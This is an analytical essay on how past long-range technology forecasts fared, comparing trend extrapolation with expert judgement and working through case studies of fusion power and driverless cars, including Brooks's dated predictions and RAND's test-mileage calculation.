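Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000, for example, was right if the event happened between 1991 and 2009. The table shows the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. Its last two columns leave out about a dozen extreme misses, and the last column includes only events that happened.

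| Method | Forecasts checked | Right within the margin | Event happened at all | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% | 33% | 10.1 |

Numerical trends were right three times as often as expert judgement, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Trends were also right more often than models, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and models had a slightly smaller average error.

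The expert forecasts did badly on both whether and when an event would happen, contrary to what Fye and colleagues had found. Part of the reason is that the methods deal with different kinds of events. A growing city that is forecast to reach ten million people by 1990 will probably get there eventually even if the date is wrong, but a predicted new kind of machine may never be built.

### One Delphi survey

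Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, one of the first large Delphi surveys, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. The low score for expert judgement therefore mostly reflects the accuracy of that one survey.

Some of its forecasts are hard to score. One was that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected they had misunderstood the forecasters in such cases. Another forecast was for "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

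The numerical trend forecasts also came from a few documents. Fifty of the 80 were from two United Nations reports on population and agriculture, whose forecasts were right 42% and 20% of the time. Another 28 came from a NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, whose forecasts were right 68% of the time. Comparing methods in this data therefore also means comparing authors, subjects and periods. NASA's engineers may simply have known their field well, and the population of a city changes more slowly than technology does.

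Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the data do not support this for expert judgement. She calculated that a random guess would be right 21% of the time and found that no method did significantly worse. The experts were right 17% of the time after she dropped the extreme misses. The gap between 17% and 21% is small enough to be chance, but that does not show that the experts did better than guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find the 21% figure convincing. It assumes that an event was equally likely to happen at any time over a span of 59 years.

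Her finding that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late is also weaker than it sounds. She could calculate the error in years only for the 236 forecasts, out of 423, whose events had happened, and leaving out the rest hides over-optimism. For example, the expert forecasts look too cautious because the 19 events with a date came on average six years earlier than predicted, but two-thirds of the events the experts predicted had not happened.

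Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasts were no less accurate further ahead. Forecasts for 10 years ahead were right 34% of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead 37%. But she counted a ten-year forecast as right if it was within three years of the actual date, and a thirty-year forecast if it was within nine, so similar success rates allow much larger errors at long range.

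### Some fields are easier

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel to assess the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were right, but the figure was below about 50% in every other field. A blogger at Hinesight later assessed all 100 himself, trying to be strict, and reached a similar total.

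Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already improving steadily and visibly in 1967. This supports the use of trends, but it doesn't show that trend models beat intuition, because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were themselves judgements. Those judgements were good where the technology was improving at a regular pace. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

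Accuracy is similarly uneven in other collections of forecasts. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a 1976 study in which George Wise sorted old predictions into 18 areas of technology and found that the share that had come true ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military equipment of 2020. Expert assessors gave them an average accuracy of 0.76, but accuracy differed greatly between technologies that gather or process information and those that act physically. This score rates how accurate each statement was, so it is not comparable with Mullins's 48%, which required forecasts to get the date right.

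If forecasters mostly draw trend lines in the predictable fields, trend lines will look accurate even if they are no better than an informed person's guess. Meng and colleagues scored both methods on the same questions for six costs, but none of these larger studies did.

### What the record leaves out

Muehlhauser studied past long-range forecasts and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many are too vague to score. Few forecasters said how confident they were, so no one can tell whether a person who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. Hardly any study compares the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a straight line through the earlier data, even though a forecaster can score well by predicting only obvious things. He also notes that forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

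Excluding vague forecasts probably removes a larger share of expert forecasts than of trend forecasts. A forecast that a computer will perform a billion calculations a second by 1985 is easy to check, while a forecast that machines will be highly intelligent by 2000 is not. Forecasters who extend numerical trends automatically produce the first kind. The studies therefore compare nearly all the trend forecasts with only the precise expert forecasts, and it's hard to say which method this favors.

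A cost forecast also only partly answers when a technology will be widely used. Suppose a technology will become widespread once its cost falls to a tenth of today's. If the cost falls 10% a year, this takes 22 years. At 15% it takes 14 years, and at 2.6%, the average projection for solar power, it takes 87. If the forecaster is wrong about the threshold and the cost has to fall to a twentieth, a 10% annual decline takes 6.6 years longer to reach it. Meng and colleagues tested how well people and models forecast a cost in a given year. No one has run the same test on the date when a technology becomes cheap enough to matter, or on how long customers then take to buy it.

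Forecasters often predict adoption with an S-curve, in which use of a technology grows quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate depends on how close the present level N is to the ceiling L:

growth rate = k × (1 − N/L)

Suppose k, the growth rate at the very start, is 40% a year. If use grew by 36% this year, the ceiling L is ten times today's level N. If it grew by 32%, the ceiling is five times today's level. A small change in one year's growth, which may be due to chance, therefore halves the estimate of the ceiling.

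The estimates are also biased. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), found that standard ways of fitting the curve put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when the technology has already covered 30% of the distance to it. A forecaster who reads a date off such a curve will tend to expect widespread use too late, or never. Wagenvoort developed a correction, which pointed to continued growth when applied to electric vehicles and solar power.

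He also assembled 120 historical records of technologies spreading and found that their growth curves are typically lopsided, unlike the symmetrical logistic curve. A curve with the typical lopsided shape was better at forecasting held-back data. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much useful energy as the whole world consumes today and more than in nearly all the scenarios of the UN's climate panel. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a factor of 36. Even a well-calibrated trend model can leave the speed of a transition very uncertain when the technology is still young.

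### Combining trends with judgement

Forecasters can use both trends and expert judgment. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from a crowd of volunteers, compared projections from historical data with forecasts that combined those projections with the crowd's views. The combined forecasts seemed more accurate, but the comparison covered few questions, and some forecasters may have seen part of the outcome before they answered. The crowd also expected facial recognition to attract more money and controversy than it did.

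By contrast, Mullins cites a 1983 experiment by Robert Carbone and colleagues in which statistical forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and changed them. Judgement is most likely to help when the expert knows something that the past data do not contain, as the offshore wind specialists did in 2015 when they expected rising costs to start falling.

For a new technology, analysts often have no source but experts until someone has collected cost data, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from a climate research centre that took part in the study by Meng and colleagues. The lack of data also explains why trend models have such a good record, since researchers can test them only on technologies that lasted long enough for cost data to accumulate.

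One way around this is to ask experts about a technology's design instead of its future cost. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at estimating the future costs of new technologies but reliable at judging how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site. Sievert and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings and matched them to the learning rates of similar past technologies. They tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar thermal power, and 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

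This is a form of reference class forecasting, with experts choosing the class. It still needs an initial cost and an assumption about how much companies will build. For fusion power, forecasters have a long record of improving experiments but no commercial plant from which to take that initial cost.

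## What do fifty years of fusion forecasts show?

A fusion power plant would use the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they merge, as they do in the Sun. It would have to make its fuel, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, very hot and dense, and keep the heat from leaking away. Physicists usually measure progress by the triple product, which is the fuel's density times its temperature times its confinement time (roughly, how long it holds its heat). The triple product is only a guide, because the same value can go with different energy gains, as Wurzel and Hsu (2021) point out in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

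Two forecasters who both predict "fusion" may mean events that are decades apart. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A power plant needs a gain far above 1 because it also loses energy in its heating equipment and in turning heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a gain of about 20 if magnets hold the fuel and about 100 if it compresses the fuel, for example with lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, became the first to pass 1. It released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but its lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

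### Forty-five remarks about the wait

People have long joked that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take. They separated estimates for a first demonstration plant from those for commercial plants and fitted lines and curves to the numbers. On the fitted curve, the wait for a demonstration plant rises to 29.2 years in 2006 and then falls to 17.8. They concluded that the joke is wrong and that progress towards fusion is accelerating.

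Adding each wait to the year of the remark gives a less cheerful picture.

| Year of remark | Fitted wait for a demonstration plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Between 1992 and 2012, the expected date for fusion slipped by almost 30 years. It then stayed at 2040 for a decade, so the expected wait fell recently only because time passed while the date stayed the same.

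The early part of this curve also has little support. Only one remark about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, a 1989 comment that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". Straight-line fits explain less than 8% of the variance for either kind of plant, and neither slope differs significantly from zero. The article also swaps the two slopes in one sentence. In its table, the expected wait fell by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. Even at 4.3 years per decade, the expected date moves 5.7 years later every ten years.

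The bigger problem is what Takeda and colleagues counted as a forecast. Their table has 46 entries (one publication appears twice), and about 13 only repeat some version of the joke. One is from a 2011 book that mentioned the "always 50 years away" notion to dispel it, and another is from a 2018 chapter that Takeda himself co-wrote. Takeda and colleagues justify including these entries by assuming that writers who repeat a number share the sentiment behind it. That assumption is hard to accept for a writer who is arguing against the number, and counting these entries uses the joke as evidence of whether the joke is true.

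Eight of the 46 entries give a wait that ends by the end of 2026, and no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. Two of the eight correctly said that fusion was "at least" 25 or 20 years away. Three are hardly forecasts: the 1986 version of the joke, the 1989 comment above and a 1991 aside about payoffs that are 30 years away. One from 2006 concerned when engineers would finish designing a plant. The other two are clear forecasts of working fusion power, and both were too early. One was a 2005 target of running a demonstration plant in 2025, and the other was a 2016 estimate that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away.

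The forecast that has held up best comes from a 1989 committee report by John Holdren and others. They expected large-scale commercial use of fusion in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later.

In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Peter Turchi (2022) remembers a different pattern from 60 years of briefings. The reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on. Laplace's rule gives a similar forecast, with an even chance of success within about as many years as the research has already lasted. The remarks about commercial plants roughly fit this pattern in 2001, when the research was about 50 years old and the fitted wait peaked at 53 years. Since then, the wait has become shorter as the research has got older.

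### The 1976 plan and its five dates

The US government wrote an explicit model of fusion's arrival long before most of these remarks. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave a date for a demonstration reactor at each of five levels of effort.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
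|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

In the planners' detailed schedule for the aggressive case, engineers would finish a machine to test ignition, the point at which the fuel heats itself, in 1985. An experimental power reactor would follow in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Good physics results would bring the last date forward to 1995, and poor ones would push it back to 2005. Depending on funding, the date could be anywhere from about 1990 to never, so by the planners' own estimates, money mattered more than physics. A slower programme wouldn't save much, because the government would have to pay the running costs for more years.

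The aggressive case needed $410 million in 1978 and over $1 billion a year by the mid-1990s, in constant dollars. Congress never approved budgets that large. In a new plan, the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) wrote that priorities had to change because energy and economic circumstances had changed. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion in 1990 dollars, roughly 30% of the total implied by the 1976 estimates. On the aggressive schedule, it would have spent more than half.

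Nobody can score the plan, because each date depended on a budget that the government never provided. The planners may still have been far too optimistic. Scientists asking for money have a reason to draw up an attractive schedule, and three major machines in a row would have had to work on time. If a minister took the 1998 date for a reactor as a plain forecast, it was at least 28 years too early.

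The planners got some things right. They warned that a practical fusion system might never be built if research continued at an arbitrary level of funding. They also listed the large machines that other countries were planning alongside America's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). Two of these, JET in Europe and JT-60 in Japan, produced the best results of the 1990s along with TFTR. The planners' most useful remark was that the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding were "finally decided by others".

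### A trend that stopped

The triple product is a second explicit model of the kind that worked well for solar panels. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the best results from tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in a magnetic field. In the usual units, the triple product was 2 × 10¹⁶ in a Soviet machine in 1969, 1.2 × 10²⁰ in an American one in 1984 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ in TFTR in 1995. That is a 40,000-fold increase in 26 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, but no tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure since.

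A forecaster in 1995 could have estimated when a tokamak would reach the level planned for ITER, the large international machine now under construction in France. That level is 7.4 × 10²¹, or 9.4 times TFTR's record, which is about 3.2 doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, the estimate would have been late 2000. But the doubling time had already risen from 1.2 years before 1984 to 4 years after it, and a more careful forecaster who used the 4-year figure would have said 2008. Wurzel and Hsu now give 2039 for ITER.

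The trend most likely stopped because nobody built the next machine. Each tokamak has a performance limit, and going beyond it takes a bigger machine or stronger magnets. The records of the 1990s came from TFTR, JET and JT-60, which governments had planned by 1976. The ignition machine that American planners wanted by 1985 was never built. Carlos Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, says that American funding surged during the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed when energy prices fell in the late 1980s, leaving the programme stagnant for 20 years. He directs a fusion research centre, so he has an interest in blaming funding, but the history of which machines were built supports his explanation.

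Physicists also stopped trying to break TFTR's triple product record. JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 reached only 28% and 18% of it, but they were meant to run for longer and to rehearse for ITER. They set a record for the fusion energy released in one experiment, at 69 megajoules. TFTR's record was partly due to its very high temperature, over 40 kiloelectronvolts, which is above the useful range of about 10 to 30. JET achieved a higher gain than TFTR in 1997 with a lower triple product.

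Solar panels got cheaper because many firms competed, and each sale helped pay for the next factory. A fusion record, by contrast, could depend on one government approving one machine. A forecaster who fitted a line to the triple product therefore also assumed, without stating it, that somebody would keep paying for larger machines.

Extrapolating the energy gain of laser fusion could repeat the mistake, because a power plant would also have to fire far more often than NIF does. NIF's gain rose from 1.5 in December 2022 to 4.13 in April 2025, doubling about every 19 months. At that rate it would reach 100 in about 2032. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, the physicist Arianna Gleason says that NIF fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would have to fire about ten times a second. Tammy Ma, of the laboratory that runs NIF, adds that the government built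 it for national security experiments and not for commercial gains.

### What the companies promised

Private investors now pay for much of the new work. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, TechSpot reports, and there are more than 50 of them. They face pressure to name early dates because it is hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has the earliest deadlines. It first said that its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company's stated goal is now just to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which requires no surplus. Helion has also removed from its website the prediction that Orion, its first commercial plant, would produce electricity by 2028,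 and now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them. One of its directors said at a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power is not expected before 2029 or 2030.

Helion's contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether beginning operations includes supplying any electricity. Anyone who wants to score the 2028 forecast should decide now what would count as meeting it.

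Physicists have also questioned Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. The design also needs the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool.

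Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that the machine was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating in the coming months and work up gradually to a gain above 1. The design figures that Wurzel and Hsu list imply a triple product about eight times TFTR's. If SPARC achieves that, it will end a pause of more than 30 years because investors paid for a new machine.

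World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company plans a 400-megawatt power plant to supply the grid in the early 2030s. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is more cautious. He told the *Financial Times* that he was confident a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, but he expects about ten years of testing after that and a commercial reactor around mid-century.

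### Forecasting the money first

The 1976 planners knew that their dates depended on money, but they didn't say how likely each budget was. A forecaster who wants a date that someone can score has to add that step:

P(reactor by year t) = sum over budgets of P(budget) × P(reactor by year t, given that budget)

A forecaster in 1976 might have given a 50% chance to research at an arbitrary level, 30% to moderate expansion and 20% to the aggressive programme. Only the aggressive programme would produce a reactor by 2000. If she thought it had a 60% chance of keeping to its schedule, her forecast for 2000 would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. These inputs are invented, but almost any cautious set would have made the plan's headline date look unlikely.

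The weak point is then the budget forecast, which may be no easier than the original question. Paz-Soldan says that support for fusion roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes with a delay, so a forecaster would have had to predict oil prices too. Over shorter periods, the input is easier to identify. A forecaster in 1995 could have asked which tokamak would break TFTR's record and when its builders would finish it. The trend line gave 2000 or 2008, but no machine on Wurzel and Hsu's list was due to reach that level before SPARC.

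Neither calculation did as well as the 1989 committee's judgement that large-scale commercial use would probably come in 2030 or later. The comparison is unfair to the 1976 planners, because the committee wrote 13 years later. But by 1985, readers of the 1976 plan could have ruled out its 1998 date by comparing its budget tables with what Congress had approved.

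## How did forecasts of driverless cars and robots turn out?

Nearly all the dates that carmakers set for driverless cars have passed, unlike most of the fusion companies' deadlines. Experimental cars drove themselves around a 60-mile urban course in 2007, and from 2015 executives competed to announce when the public would ride in driverless cars.

### Promises with dates

The table lists six of these promises. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts four of them, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the other two publicly.

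| Company | Year of promise | Promise | Due | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale |
| Ford | 2016 | Driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | None in production |
| Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Lyft gave up its own self-driving project that year |
| Tesla | 2016 | A car that drives itself across the United States | 2017 | No such drive |
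| General Motors | 2018 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | None in production |
| Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that it began with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as met.

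If each executive had been equally likely to name a date too early or too late, and their errors had been independent, the chance of 18 misses in the same direction would have been 1 in 262,144. But the executives were all betting on the same technology and reading about one another's plans, so the 18 misses may amount to only two or three separate mistakes. Brooks may also have chosen the boldest predictions to chart.

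The promises are weak evidence about intuition because the people who made them could have announced earlier dates than they privately expected. As with the fusion start-ups, an early date helps to raise money, and it can also attract customers. Brooks says that many Tesla buyers paid extra for software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

Companies spent heavily on the technology, which is consistent with believing the forecast dates but doesn't show which date anyone thought most likely. Rinehart cites an estimate that investors had put in at least $160 billion by late 2022. A company can sensibly spend billions on something with a one-in-five chance of success if the prize is big enough.

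Forecasters who weren't selling cars are more likely to have made honest errors. Business Insider projected 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020, though its analysts may have relied on what the companies told them. The Insurance Information Institute was more cautious, saying in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads, or until 2028 to 2033. That forecast may still be too early, but it has already held up longer than every promise in the table.

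### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners and had worked on AI and robots for 42 years when he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He argued that new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by expecting the slow ones to keep up with the fast ones. He explained many of his dates but did no written arithmetic, so they are holistic judgements.

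The next table shows some of Brooks's predictions about cars, robots and AI. The last column combines his January 2026 scorecard with his August 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Event | Brooks's date | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | Not before 2021 | Several services, all with remote human helpers |
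| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in one major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close in San Francisco |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, ten planned for 2026 |
| A city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | No city has plans for one |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
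| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A talking assistant with long-term memory, in use | 2025 | Not yet, in Brooks's view |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from van to hallway | Not before 2025 | None |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

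Most of these predictions can be wrong only if the event happens too early. "Not before 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2100 or never. Someone could have built an excellent record so far by predicting "not before 2100" for every fashionable technology. Brooks took a real risk by choosing much nearer dates, and for a few events he also gave a closing date. The event in his language-model prediction happened within its window. He says the prediction about city areas is in grave danger of missing its closing date.

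He thinks he was a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 found him gloomy. Electric cars would have to more than triple their 2025 share of sales to reach 30%. He had hoped governments would fund basic research on robots for elderly care, but they didn't. He also expected a lab demonstration of doorstep delivery by about now.

His hardest prediction to judge is the one about driverless taxis that let riders choose where they are picked up and dropped off. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He has not accepted it as a plain miss, because remote staff tell the cars what to do when they get stuck and the cars don't always pick up or drop off where he wants. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing".

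He is being generous to himself. In August he decided to count taxis with remote helpers toward the 50-city prediction, because the world had changed, and he still expects to be right. If he used the same standard for the 2032 prediction, the only remaining objection would be that the car sometimes stops down the street. The earliest prediction in the table may also be a narrow miss, because Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, three months before the first date he allowed.

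Brooks's forecast of when driverless taxis would arrive was further off than those of some of the executives. If arrival means that anyone in a big city can hail a car with nobody in it, it happened in San Francisco in 2024. Ford promised its own car for 2021 and never delivered it, but as a forecast of when any company would offer such taxis, its date was three years too early, while Brooks's was at least eight years too late. Brooks was much closer on how far the technology would spread. He expected a very slow rollout, while Lyft expected most of its rides to be driverless by 2021.

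He uses a calculation only for the 50-city prediction. Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong. The simplest timeline model gives a similar answer. If the number of cities doubles every year from ten at the end of 2026, it reaches 50 about 2.3 years later, in spring 2029. This assumes that new cities will be no harder than the first ten, but Waymo has made no promises about places with heavy snow.

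### What Brooks missed about AI

Brooks gets credit for predicting that something big would arrive in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key idea. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had come out in June 2017. He says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. At the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

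The prediction was also for something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as many more layers of the same kind of network. He had expected popular articles by 2020 saying that the era of deep learning was over, so he was wrong about the general direction of AI even though the date fits.

His judgement on the talking assistant can be disputed in the other direction. In January 2026 he scored his prediction as too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own and, he said, would need an extra mechanism for it. By then, OpenAI had given ChatGPT a way to draw on a user's past conversations. Whether that counts as long-term context depends on how strictly one reads the 2018 prediction.

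Brooks chose the questions he answered, which helps any forecaster's record. He nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin, then around $14,000, would fall to $200, but dropped the prediction because he knew nothing about the subject.

### The RAND mileage calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published *Driving to Safety*, an explicit model of how far driverless cars would have to travel before anyone could be sure they were safe. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

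Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a company needs so many death-free miles that a fleet with rate F would manage them only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

If the fatality rate F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required test distance n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, the best known, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

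That is the minimum, since it assumes perfect luck. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed to show that the cars are better than human drivers. If H is the human rate and A is the fraction by which the cars improve on it, their formula simplifies to

n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. For cars that are twice as safe, it is about 1.1 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so a cautious guess about how safe the cars will be makes n much larger.

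Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so proportionally fewer miles are needed to test for them. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take the fleet two months, would be enough to rule out an injury rate worse than that of human drivers.

The data available in 2016 were not enough even for this. In the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Paddock said that 10 million miles would still not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety. For injuries, that proved too pessimistic, because the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers was large enough to detect in fewer miles. By late 2023, Waymo had a study of 7.1 million driverless miles. According to Rinehart, it found 2.80 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.41 for Waymo's cars, or about 3 crashes where 20 would be expected.

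### Waymo's miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they were covering over 4 million miles a week in March, so they probably passed 275 million in July. That weekly pace is nearly ten times that of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

That alone doesn't mean Waymo's cars have passed RAND's test, which requires that nobody died. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. They show 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The human death rate has also changed, and at the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, RAND's target would be 250 million miles.

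The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The company chose the comparison, which adjusts the human figure upward for crashes not reported to the police. But a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from IIHS, a safety institute that American insurers fund. The study's figures for all crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

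Kalra and Paddock correctly expected that no company could prove its cars' safety record on deaths before putting them into service, and that pilot services might be needed first. Waymo opened to the public after driving a tiny fraction of the required miles, and six years later it has only just driven enough for the easiest test of that record.

*Driving to Safety* estimated how long 100 cars would take to drive enough miles to prove their death rate, not when driverless taxis would arrive. Its answer of 12.5 years gives late 2028 for a fleet starting in 2016. Waymo reached that mileage about two years sooner, but the close match is mostly coincidence. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had over 1,800 cars by August 2025. More than three-quarters of its miles came after the first 56.7 million, which its researchers analysed in a 2025 paper, and the cars drove those later miles while carrying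 customers instead of testing. A forecaster who had included proving the death rate as a required step in a probability chain would have been far too pessimistic, because regulators never required it.

### Why demonstrations mislead

RAND's formula also shows that a successful demonstration proves little. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars in 2004, and the best car covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile desert course. A car from Stanford won the next year, and in 2007 several cars finished the 60-mile urban course. These results made the problem look nearly solved.

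By the same formula, the failure rate after n miles without a failure could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. For 60 miles, that is one failure every 20 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. The gap between the reliability the race established and that of human drivers was therefore a factor of about 26,000, or nearly 15 doublings.

If reliability had doubled every year from 2007, the 15 doublings needed for human-level driving would have taken until 2022, which is close to what happened. But nobody in 2007 had measured the doubling time. A doubling time of eight months would have given 2017 and one of two years 2037, so a forecaster could have used the same formula to support either Musk or Brooks. With any of these doubling times, she could still have seen that most of the work remained after the race.

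Companies also choose what to show. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself. Rinehart reports that a former Tesla engineer later testified to helping stage the video, and that the car had crashed.

The failures that demonstrations miss mostly happen in rare situations. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, and investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Some rare situations also affect many cars at once, causing problems that a test of one car would not reveal. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. The cars met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. Stationary cars blocked junctions,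 and Waymo paused the service.

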